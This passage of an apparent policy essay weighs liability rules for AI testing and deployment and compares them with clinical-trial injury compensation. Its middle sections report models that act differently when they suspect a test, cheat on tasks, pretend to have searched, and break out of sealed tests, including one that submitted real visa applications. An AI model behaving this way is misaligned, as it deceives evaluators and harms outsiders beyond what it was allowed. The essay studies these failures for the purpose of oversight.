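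Finally, the model treats *s* as fixed, whether or not the developer tests. That is reasonable under strict liability, but under negligence, testing can reduce a developer's liability after release. Weil gives the example of a company that does all the standard red-teaming before releasing an AI model. A criminal then tricks the model into running a huge internet scam. The company would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. A negligence rule for deployment harm gives developers a strong reason to run the tests a court would expect and little reason to run others, which probably include any adversarial test that nobody has tried before.

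### How much deployment harm developers pay for

*s* depends on how often victims sue and win, how much of their loss a court awards, and how much of the award the developer can pay. If victims win compensation for half of the harm, courts award 80% of the loss, and the developer can pay half of the award, *s* is 20%. None of these figures is especially low, but together they put the developer at the strict liability threshold, where it has no reason to test.

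Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had often treated defendants who are never held liable and defendants who cannot pay as the same problem. The distinction matters for AI because the two problems need different remedies. Better access to evidence helps victims win their cases, but it will not help them collect from a bankrupt company.

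People harmed by a released model face several obstacles to winning a lawsuit. Arnold warned the Senate that courts may treat a criminal's misuse of a model as an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm. Courts may also decide that nobody could have foreseen an ability the model was not known to have. Developers may argue that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers text written by an AI. Arnold thinks the better reading of the law is that it does not, but he wanted Congress to settle the matter.

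For some harms, *s* may be close to zero. Weil notes that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI interference in an election or the spread of misinformation. A victim might also win in court but be unable to collect because the developer has no substantial assets in the victim's country. In the model, if a developer's main risks are of these kinds, immunity for testing harm would not affect its decision to test. The developer would need another reason to test, such as a legal duty or concern for its reputation.

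Arnold proposed making each company that shares responsibility for an AI injury liable for the full amount. The victim could then sue any one of them, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. This would raise *s* for a large developer whose model a small company had built into a product, because the victim would no longer depend on the small company's ability to pay.

### Developers that cannot pay

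Liability cannot fully deter a company that is too poor to pay for the harm it causes, like the small evaluator with $2 million described earlier. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) found that such a company may engage in too much risky activity and take too little care.

In the model above, a developer with $100 million can never pay for more than 20% of a $500 million loss, even if every victim sues and wins. Under strict liability for testing harm, the prospect of paying that much is not quite enough to make the developer run the contained test.

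But a shortage of assets can reduce *t* as well as *s*. Suppose the $10 million of expected testing harm is a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. The developer with $100 million would expect to pay only $1 million for it, so spending $2 million on containment would no longer make sense. Although strictly liable, it would run the test without containment if *s* exceeded 16%, almost as if it had immunity.

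Shavell found that this weakening of care is less severe under negligence, because taking reasonable care removes the liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Suppose the developer has $210 million and containment cuts the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, containment saves the developer about $1.9 million in expected payments, less than the $2 million it costs. Under negligence, it saves $2.1 million, so the developer pays for it. The two savings are close here because containment removes nearly all the risk.

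*On the Judgment Proof Problem* disputes Shavell's ranking, which assumes that taking care takes effort but not money. If care costs money, the article argues, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. One reason is that a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway, which makes precautions slightly cheaper for it. Containment does mostly cost money, but with accidents this rare the discount is only a few thousand dollars, which doesn't change the result in the example.

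A government could require developers to buy liability insurance. If the premium reflects the expected harm, a developer with few assets must consider the full risk when deciding whether to release a model or run a live trial. Shavell showed that this works well when insurers can observe how much care the company takes. If they cannot, compulsory insurance may reduce care, because an uninsured company at least has its own assets to lose. His hypothetical example is a utility whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains the operators of a nuclear plant.

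AI insurers would have a similar problem with red-teaming, since a developer can run many easy tests. Weil expects insurers to rely on evaluations to decide which systems to cover and what to charge. An insurer that could tell a rigorous test from an easy one might give developers a better reason to test than the distant threat of a lawsuit.

Another option is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell objected that this excludes companies that could pay for the harm they are likely to do, though not for the worst accident. A chemical plant might have expected accident losses of $100,000 but could do several million dollars of damage. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would keep out some companies that would be willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) returned to this concern in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. For AI, such a rule might exclude small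 evaluators that find faults the large developers miss.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known American suits over harm from released AI systems concern chatbots. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to artificial characters, alleging that it was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families alleged that its chatbots had provided sexual content to children or encouraged self-harm or violence. The company settled five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

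The settlements suggest that *s* is above zero even for harm as hard to prove as a chatbot's part in a suicide. But a settlement sets no precedent. Arnold complained in 2023 that for more than a decade courts had avoided deciding whether AI systems counted as products. The answer matters because in product liability cases courts focus on whether a safer design was feasible, and they can hold every company that helped supply the system liable.

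Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, although investors had once valued it at $1 billion. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. In the model, a company with those assets could pay at most 10% to 20% of a $500 million loss, which is too little for strict liability to make it run the contained test.

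Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The bankruptcy court approved rules on November 4 for selling substantially all of the company's assets, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Families with unresolved claims may have to share the proceeds with the company's other creditors.

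After the first lawsuits, the company made its product safer by adding messages that directed users to mental health resources and stopping people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Liability may have encouraged these changes, but senators were also investigating the company. The changes are evidence that the company took more care after an injury, but not that it tested more before release. A start-up that expects either to succeed spectacularly or to run out of money may have little reason to pay for a test that would mainly protect it from lawsuits several years later.

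### The two European directives

The European Union considered two directives that would have raised *s*. The European Commission proposed the first, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove causation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

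The second, the new Product Liability Directive, became law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive covers only products that first go on sale or into use after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. Developers change their models often, so the new rules could soon cover many existing AI products.

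The directive addresses several problems of proof. According to the law firm Covington (2025), which updated its survey in August 2026, courts may presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. They may also presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If a case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, a victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to provide security updates while they control the product.

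Defendants will also have to disclose evidence. This should help victims win, but it could also make records of testing more damaging to defendants in court. Denmark's draft law would allow courts to order a defendant to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland's would limit disclosure orders to existing evidence.

A manufacturer may still have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Covington lists nine countries that have chosen to keep this defense, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defense should do little to discourage existing tests, because a developer that skips a test cannot easily argue that a fault the test would have found was undiscoverable. But it could weaken the incentive to invent new tests, because a better test makes more faults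 discoverable and its inventor may then lose the defense.

The directive covers only some types of loss, which also limits its effect on *s*. These include injury, psychological harm, property damage and the loss or corruption of data, and the directive removes the €500 deductible for property damage that Januschewsky (2026) describes in *Neue Produkthaftung*. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will not have to pay under the directive for money the agent loses. Only individuals can claim, so a business hacked by a released agent would need another legal basis. If four-fifths of the $500 million loss in the model consisted of financial losses and harm to businesses, the directive alone could not raise *s* above 20%.

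The directive's effect will also vary by country, because each member state has to pass its own law to implement it. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and eight other countries had published bills, according to Covington. On December 4, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

European politicians disagree about whether to go further. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. According to Jahangir, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen agrees with Kokalari. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine the largest developers for breaking the act. Like damages, a fine can give a developer a reason to test, but it does not compensate anyone.

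The Product Liability Directive would normally raise *s* without changing *t*, because an AI model still in testing is not yet on the market. That makes a developer more willing to test but gives it no new reason to protect outsiders during the test. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In the model, a developer with immunity for testing harm and an *s* of 10% runs no test. If a new law made the developer pay for all testing harm but also raised *s* to 30%, it would buy the containment and run the test.

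## Whether a test can be realistic without exposing outsiders

If contained tests find nearly as many faults as uncontained ones, strict liability for testing harm mostly leads to better containment. If they find far fewer, it also deprives the public of knowledge that could have prevented harm after release. In the model above, which uses invented figures, an uncontained test had a 10% chance of finding the fault and left society $33 million better off. A contained test matches that if its own chance is at least 8.5%, so containment is worth paying for unless it misses more than about one in seven of the faults an uncontained test would find.

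### What realism adds

People who write a test can include only the situations they have thought of, and users bring others. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It was the only significant new kind of misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 series.

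Real use is also longer and messier than most tests. Users argue with a model that refuses. An agent writing software may make hundreds of tool calls (requests to run a program, edit a file or contact a service), many of which depend on something outside the conversation. Live services also fail at awkward moments, and Williams and colleagues observe that these failures often lead models to misbehave.

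A developer can add some realism to a test without endangering anyone. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven household and laboratory tasks with a hidden danger, such as moving a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. When Alt described the scene in a chat and asked what a robot should do, the models chose the dangerous action in 14% of trials. When they controlled a simulated robot arm, they took it in 47%, although they had the same information. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models showed no measurable change. For some models, then, a test in text alone would have missed most of the danger that the simulation revealed.

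However, a model may still realize that a task is a test rather than real work when the test is connected to the internet. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

### Models that recognize a test

A model will look safer than it is if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and more dangerous than it is if it thinks its surroundings are fake and does things it would never do to real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to the UK AI Security Institute's own incident, warns of both errors in its simulated tests, and a developer that doesn't know which error is larger can't correct for either.

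In several experiments, researchers changed what a model believed about the test without changing the task. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that altered the internal activity of Qwen3, an open-weight model, to suppress the idea that it was being tested. Its compliance with harmful requests that looked real rose from 20.1% to 41.8%. But strengthening the idea also made models comply more, so the alteration may have affected more than their awareness of being tested. OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research found in 2025 that removing this awareness reliably increased misbehavior, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026).

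One line in the prompt can greatly change how a model behaves in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

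Other effects are much smaller. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), researchers deleted a sentence about being in a test from the reasoning of Qwen 3 32B and let the model continue. Keeping a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by about four percentage points compared with deleting it, while keeping one about a test of ability made no significant difference. The model sometimes brought up being in a test again after the deletion, so the true effect may be larger.

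OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction when it compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test changed little, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and true and false descriptions moved the rate opposite ways. The models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrong had the largest gaps. So an artificial test can also make a safe model look unsafe, and a developer that acts on the result may delay the model's release.

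Testers can't rule out that a model has recognized a test by reading its reasoning for signs of suspicion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six open-weight models. For every model, the detector distinguished test questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The detector may partly have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model said too often that it was in a test.

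The problem seems to be getting worse. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of whether this made those choices better or worse. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

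### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid many of the clues that reveal a test by building it from recordings of real use. Williams and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who had let OpenAI use their data, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Nobody receives that reply, so it can't hurt anyone. When they asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. The share of replayed conversations it labeled as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones.

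The study also compared the failures it predicted before release with those found afterward. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results from real use. They analyzed earlier models in retrospect. Among failures whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. The researchers could compare replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts only for disallowed content, such as sexual material, where replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to guessing.

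Replay was less good at predicting how often failures would happen, and overall it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers blame most of the largest errors on differences between the replay environment and the real one, so even in replay a lack of realism hid failures.

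Rare failures are even harder to predict. If a failure happens once in every 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it, and a developer would need to replay about 30 million for a 95% chance. The recordings also come from people using an older model, so they don't show what criminals will try with a more capable one. The replay results are good evidence that sealed tests can predict a chatbot's everyday misbehavior, but much weaker evidence that they can predict whether an agent will break into other computers.

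### Replicas of networks

Agents are difficult to test by replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. According to Williams and colleagues, rebuilding every outside system an agent might use can be practically impossible, but an unreleased model acting on live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

As a partial solution, they had another language model imitate the tools' replies. They then showed a third model pairs of real and imitated runs from OpenAI employees' coding work and asked which was real. At first the third model mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator a copy of the code, records of past replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment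 Scaffolds* (2026) describes another approach, which runs the model inside the software that will connect it to its tools after release.

Both methods work best when the agent does roughly what earlier agents did. An agent looking for a way into an unfamiliar network will soon try something that was never recorded. A replica also contains only the systems and weaknesses its builders chose to include, so testing in it can't reveal an attack through one they left out.

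### Partners, volunteers and early users

A consenting partner, like the bank described earlier, can supply the live systems and unplanned events that a replica lacks, and a contract can specify who pays for damage. But a partner will probably offer the systems it can most easily repair, and its staff may behave differently if they know about the test. Its customers and suppliers still haven't agreed to the test.

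Developers can also study their own staff. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It used recordings of its employees' work with Claude Code, a programming agent, to judge how realistic its tests were. Employees are easy to recruit and compensate, but people who work on AI all day are unlikely to make the mistakes other users make.

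Volunteers recruited with an incentive are more varied. WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, came from people who agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Their estimates of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. Some of that difference must come from the age of the conversations. But volunteers also choose to take part, and someone planning a fraud is unlikely to sign up. A volunteer's consent doesn't cover other people, such as a stranger the volunteer's agent emails.

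In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few users first and watches what happens. Suppose a fault harms an outsider once in every 100,000 conversations. A first stage of 300,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of revealing the fault and would cause three accidents on average, while a full release of 100 million conversations would cause about 1,000. Staging is therefore better for the public, but it is bad for the people harmed in the first stage unless someone compensates them. It is also a poor way to look for catastrophes, because the first one may happen during the first stage.

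A staged release may also change which liability rule applies, because once the first users have the model, a court may treat any harm it causes as coming from a released product. A developer liable for all the harm its model causes in testing, but for little of the harm it causes after release, would then have a reason to call its live trial an early release.

### The government practices of October 2026

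On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on how to run such tests. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents. It covers preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

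Before a test, the agencies want developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict network connections to an approved list where possible, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They also want developers to hold drills, work with independent auditors and be able to stop an agent quickly. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents, and want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

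Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that after an incident, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before starting again. They should also contact the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies ask them to track near misses too.

The document calls these practices voluntary, and the NSA (2026) says only that the agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt them. A court could still use them as evidence of what a careful developer does, which could affect how realistic tests are. The agencies allow connected tests, with monitored network access, when a task requires it. They also recommend telling agents clearly what is off limits, which is sensible in most tests but defeats the purpose of testing what an agent does when its limits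 are unclear, the situation in which Anthropic's models behaved worst. A developer might need to depart from the advice to run that test, and would want to do so in a well-sealed environment.

### Tests that developers believed were sealed

Supporters of strict liability can reply that the worry about lost knowledge has little to do with what happened in 2026. Most of the break-ins came from tests that the developers thought were sealed. Nobody had decided that a connected test was worth the danger to outsiders. If the prospect of paying for the damage had led the developers to build better seals, they would still have learned everything they had planned to learn.

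This reply is strong on the developers' choices but weaker on what they learned, because the accidents revealed behavior that Anthropic's planned audits had missed. Even so, Anthropic and the UK institute both later studied that behavior in simulations, so sealed tests can apparently measure a failure once someone knows what to simulate. If so, the special value of contact with the real world is that it reveals new kinds of failure, and a developer might need only a few closely supervised connected tests for that, rather than thousands.

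The reply also depends on a clear distinction between a failed seal and a decision to expose the public. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. A developer that knows this and still runs a skilled hacking agent behind an ordinary seal is accepting some risk to outsiders, even if it plans to keep the test sealed. The reply doesn't cover the UK institute's case, because the institute connected its test on purpose.

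Anthropic's visa applications fall somewhere in between. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The practice copy did not protect outsiders because the model could also reach the real site.

Developers have tightened their tests since then, but Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers' ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do. That weakens the incentive to improve containment under any liability rule, because a developer that misses most of its containment failures will underestimate how much damage they do and how often it might have to pay for it.

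## What happened to clinical trials when sponsors had to pay for injuries

In many countries, companies and universities that test drugs on people have long had to pay for injuries even when nobody was careless. Their experience shows how testers respond to a duty much like the one supporters of strict liability want for AI developers. The duty normally falls on the trial's sponsor, which is the company, university or public body that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it.

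Negligence law serves injured participants badly. Chingarande and Moodley (2018), in *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury*, point out that a researcher can do everything properly and still injure someone, because a new drug may have unforeseeable effects. Even a careless researcher may escape liability if the participant develops a disease, such as cancer, that people also get outside trials. Under no-fault compensation, the participant must still prove that the trial caused the injury.

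### What a trial policy covers

Most sponsors meet this duty by buying insurance. *A python's embrace?* (Winters, 2026), a history of the practice, describes the main policy that covered the University of Oxford's trials during the COVID-19 pandemic. It covered injured participants without requiring proof of fault, up to a total of £10 million a year, unless the local investigators or contractors had departed from the trial's written protocol.

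Policies may also limit the payment per person and the time for making a claim. In a Dutch trial of aspirin and spinal surgery, described in *Aspin*, the compulsory insurance covered up to €750,000 per participant, €5 million for the whole trial and €7.5 million a year for all the sponsor's research. It applied to harm that appeared during the trial or within four years afterward, so it would not cover a cancer that appeared ten years after the trial.

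Insurers want to know who will take part, where and in what kind of trial. Winters reports that they may refuse to cover trials involving pregnant women or children with diseases such as HIV, or charge much more for them. If the number of sites or participants changes, updating the policy often takes weeks.

Insurers do not publish their pricing formulas, and Russia is unusual in having a fixed price per participant. Elsewhere, only a few totals are public. A trial in eight EU countries and Turkey spent €365,000 on premiums in the mid-2000s. Oxford's COPCOV trial, which tested whether hydroxychloroquine and a related malaria drug could prevent COVID-19, spent about £110,000 on local policies, or about £24 for each of its 4,652 participants. That figure excludes the trial's share of the university's main policy and a pandemic surcharge, neither of which is public.

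### Germany, the EU, Britain and the United States

Germany requires insurance for clinical trials. In the early 1980s, its law required cover of at least 500,000 Deutschmarks for a participant who died or could never work again. *A checklist for clinical trials in rare disease* gives a more recent requirement of €500,000 per participant, compared with €1 million in Italy. Injured participants in Germany can claim directly from the insurer, so they are protected if the sponsor goes bankrupt.

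The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which fully replaced an older directive in 2022, requires every member state to have a system for compensating injured participants. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent, so national rules still differ. The regulation does not prevent participants from suing. According to *Identifying obstacles hindering the conduct of academic-sponsored trials for drug repurposing*, the regulation exempts "low-intervention" trials, which add minimal risk or burden, from needing this special national cover.

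Britain has relied more on industry guidelines. *Clinical Trial Compensation Guidelines* (2014), from the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, the ABPI, requires member companies to make a legally binding promise of no-fault compensation in Phase I trials (the earliest tests in people) that offer participants no prospect of benefit. For later phases, it recommends a promise that is not legally binding and covers only serious, lasting injuries. A company can pay less, or nothing, to a patient who accepted a known risk in the hope of getting better. In these later phases, it owes nothing merely because the drug did not work or the patient received a placebo.

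Under the British guidelines, if a sponsor hires another organization to run a Phase I trial, an injured volunteer can expect quick payment, while the two organizations settle separately who bears the cost. A similar rule would help victims of AI tests. It would have spared the victims of the break-ins involving Irregular from having to find out whose mistake was to blame.

US federal law does not impose a general duty to compensate injured trial participants, but some institutions do so voluntarily. The University of Washington has funded a no-fault plan since 1979 that offers free care at the institution and covers other costs only up to about $10,000, according to Winters. Participants must give up their right to sue before they can claim.

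### How often sponsors pay

No-fault compensation has been cheap in Japan, at least for ordinary trials. *High Rate of Awarding Compensation for Claims of Injuries* surveyed 44 drug companies about 183 trials completed between April 2009 and March 2010, excluding Phase I trials on healthy volunteers. The 32,318 patients made 250 claims, not counting those they withdrew, and the companies paid 247. They also paid two patients who had not claimed.

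Of the 249 patients who received money, 229 got only medical expenses, in some cases with a small allowance for costs such as travel. The other 20, about one in every 1,600 participants, also received monetary compensation for the injury. Japan's public insurance paid 70% of the medical bills, so the scheme cost the companies less than it would in a country where they had to pay the whole bill. Injury rates vary between hospitals. *Serious adverse events and compensation in registration trials* reports eight compensation events among 284 participants at one Japanese university hospital over five years.

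Winters found no data showing that insurers pay as reliably elsewhere, and an investigator in Niger told her that an injured participant there would probably never receive the money. Where that is true, compulsory insurance could add to the cost of a trial without helping the people injured in it.

### Delays and the effect on European trials

Delay was a bigger problem for COPCOV than the premiums. Only two of the 76 countries its investigators approached had begun recruiting by early 2021, when vaccines became available. Slow regulators and ethics committees caused much of the delay, but insurance held up approval by as much as nine months in some countries.

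Winters reports that the trial arranged insurance for 17 countries, although Oxford's staff believed that only four of them required it by law. Nepal had no such law, but arranging a policy there took seven months. The investigators asked to start before the final payment had gone through, arguing that further delay was riskier than a gap in the insurance. University administrators refused to expose Oxford to the financial risk, and the department eventually agreed to bear it.

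Hydroxychloroquine had a strong safety record, and neither Oxford nor the research unit leading the trial had faced a major claim in forty years. But the administrator who assessed the risk told Winters that "reputational damage is everything". Administrators may get the blame for an accident but little credit for a useful finding, so they may block a test even when its expected damages are small. AI companies' lawyers could have the same incentive.

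Between 2000 and 2012, 31 European countries introduced a duty to compensate, which should make it possible to measure how compulsory insurance affected the number of trials there. But nobody seems to have separated its effect from that of other changes. An EU directive that came into force in 2004 raised both insurance premiums and administrative costs, so a fall in trials after that date would not show that liability was responsible.

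*Identifying obstacles hindering the conduct of academic-sponsored trials for drug repurposing* comes closest to an answer. It examined six academic trials of existing drugs for rare diseases and found that insurance was "not perceived as a hurdle". However, these trials had won funding and planned for insurance from the start. The study covered only trials that went ahead, so it missed any researchers who gave up because they could not get insurance.

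Insurance was more trouble for FOR-DMD, a trial in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. According to *A checklist for clinical trials in rare disease*, the trial's organizers had not anticipated that requirements would differ between countries, and they had to renegotiate their budget. Italy then changed its rules before the trial began, which caused further cost and delay. The European evidence suggests that well-funded sponsors can manage compulsory no-fault cover. The evidence is less reassuring for small academic groups, especially since some funders, including the Wellcome Trust, will not let them charge the premiums directly to a grant.

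Lower premiums for careful sponsors could also encourage safer trials, but sponsors cannot count on getting them, for two reasons. Winters cites studies finding that the insurance a country or ethics committee requires often has little to do with the trial's risk. Insurers also have little public data on past injuries.

### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, six healthy young men in London took TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing for certain cancers and immune diseases. Parexel, an American research contractor, ran the trial. According to *TGN1412*, the men began having severe reactions within minutes of the first infusion, as their immune cells rapidly released inflammatory proteins. TeGenero had based the starting dose on animal tests, which proved a poor guide to the drug's effect on people. *Ten years after the 'Elephant Man' drug trial* (Matthews and Baker,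 2016) reports that all six men were in intensive care within 16 hours.

TeGenero had insured the trial for £2 million under a no-fault arbitration scheme, according to PharmaTimes' *London drug trial victims get compensation*. Split equally among the six men, that would have been about £333,000 each, which might not have been enough for someone with a lifelong disability. Dyer (2006), in *Payment offered to injured trial participants has strings attached*, reported that the men were first offered £5,000 each if they agreed to let an arbitrator decide the final amount.

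TeGenero filed for insolvency in July. It blamed the accident for driving away investors, so a cap on damages would probably not have saved it. Pharmafile's *Company behind Northwick Park trial files for insolvency* reports that the British regulator's preliminary findings cleared the company of wrongdoing. The men might therefore have lost a negligence case against it, and if they had won, they could have struggled to collect damages.

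A year after the trial, TeGenero's victims had each received £10,000 from the insurance, and lawyers for four of them were negotiating with the insurers of Parexel, another company involved (The Pharma Letter's *TGN-1412 victims' lawyers hold talks with Parexel* (2007)). The patients with failed jaw implants had similarly turned to DuPont. The no-fault policy was better than nothing, but its limit was too low. A policy like the one in the Dutch aspirin trial would have covered up to €4.5 million for six people.

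### India's rules of 2013

India is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because it greatly expanded sponsors' liability in 2013 and narrowed it again less than two years later. The number of trials there had grown quickly after 2005, partly because they were cheap to run. In 2012, a health-rights group asked the Supreme Court to intervene, alleging that researchers had enrolled people without proper consent and failed to compensate the injured. Chingarande and Moodley report that documents before the court showed that 2,868 participants had died between 2005 and 2012 and that the families of only 82 had received compensation. Many of the others had probably died of the diseases for which they had joined the trials.

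On January 30, 2013, India's government made sponsors responsible for trial-related injuries and deaths, whether or not anyone was at fault. Sponsors also had to provide free medical care "as long as required" to anyone injured during a trial, apparently even if the trial had not caused the injury (BioCentury's *India requiring compensation for clinical trial injuries/deaths* (2013)). An injury counted as trial-related if it resulted from the drug's failure to work as intended or from the use of a placebo.

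Singh (2013), in *India's regulatory reforms on compensation*, objected that sponsors run trials to find out whether a drug works, so requiring them to pay when it fails treats an ordinary result as an injury. Even people who wanted more generous compensation thought the rules went too far. In *India Releases New Rules on Clinical Trial Injury*, the American bioethicist Fernandez Lynch (2013) called US policy "woefully inadequate" but asked whether sponsors would now take their trials out of India.

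Sponsors also could not predict how much they would have to pay, because the rules left the amount to committees. The regulator later adopted a formula:

compensation = *B* × *F* × *R* / 99.37

*B* is a base amount, *F* depends on the participant's age, and *R* depends on how likely the participant was to die anyway. With a base of 800,000 rupees (about $13,000), payments for a death ranged from 400,000 rupees, for a patient over 65 who was expected to die soon, to 7.29 million rupees, for a young, healthy volunteer. The health activist Chandra Gulhati told The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical research* that before the reforms, the most a family could expect was about 300,000 rupees.

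The definition of a trial-related injury mattered even more than the amount of compensation, as a rough calculation shows. In 2011, about 70,000 people took part in Indian trials and 438 of them died. The government attributed 16 of the deaths to the trials. At $13,000 per death, compensation for those 16 would have cost sponsors about $3 per participant, while compensation for all 438 would have cost about $81. The 2013 rules did not quite require payment for every death, but a sponsor testing a drug on dying patients could not be sure which deaths a committee would blame on the drug's failure to work.

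### Why approvals fell and recovered

The yearly numbers, except for 2015, come from government answers to India's lower house of parliament: Lok Sabha's *Clinical Trials* (2012), Lok Sabha's *Approval of Applications for Clinical Trials* (2015) and Lok Sabha's *Clinical Trials* (2019). The 2015 figure comes from Mondaq's *Changes to the Regulatory Framework for Clinical Trials in India* and may not be comparable, since Mondaq gives a lower figure for 2014 than the government does.

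| Year | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 492 | 488 |
| 2010 | 546 | 529 |
| 2011 | 306 | 283 |
| 2012 | 480 | 253 |
| 2013 | 207 | 73 |
| 2014 | 230 | 198 |
| 2015 | – | 81 |
| 2016 | – | 129 |
| 2017 | – | 213 |
| 2018 | – | 196 |

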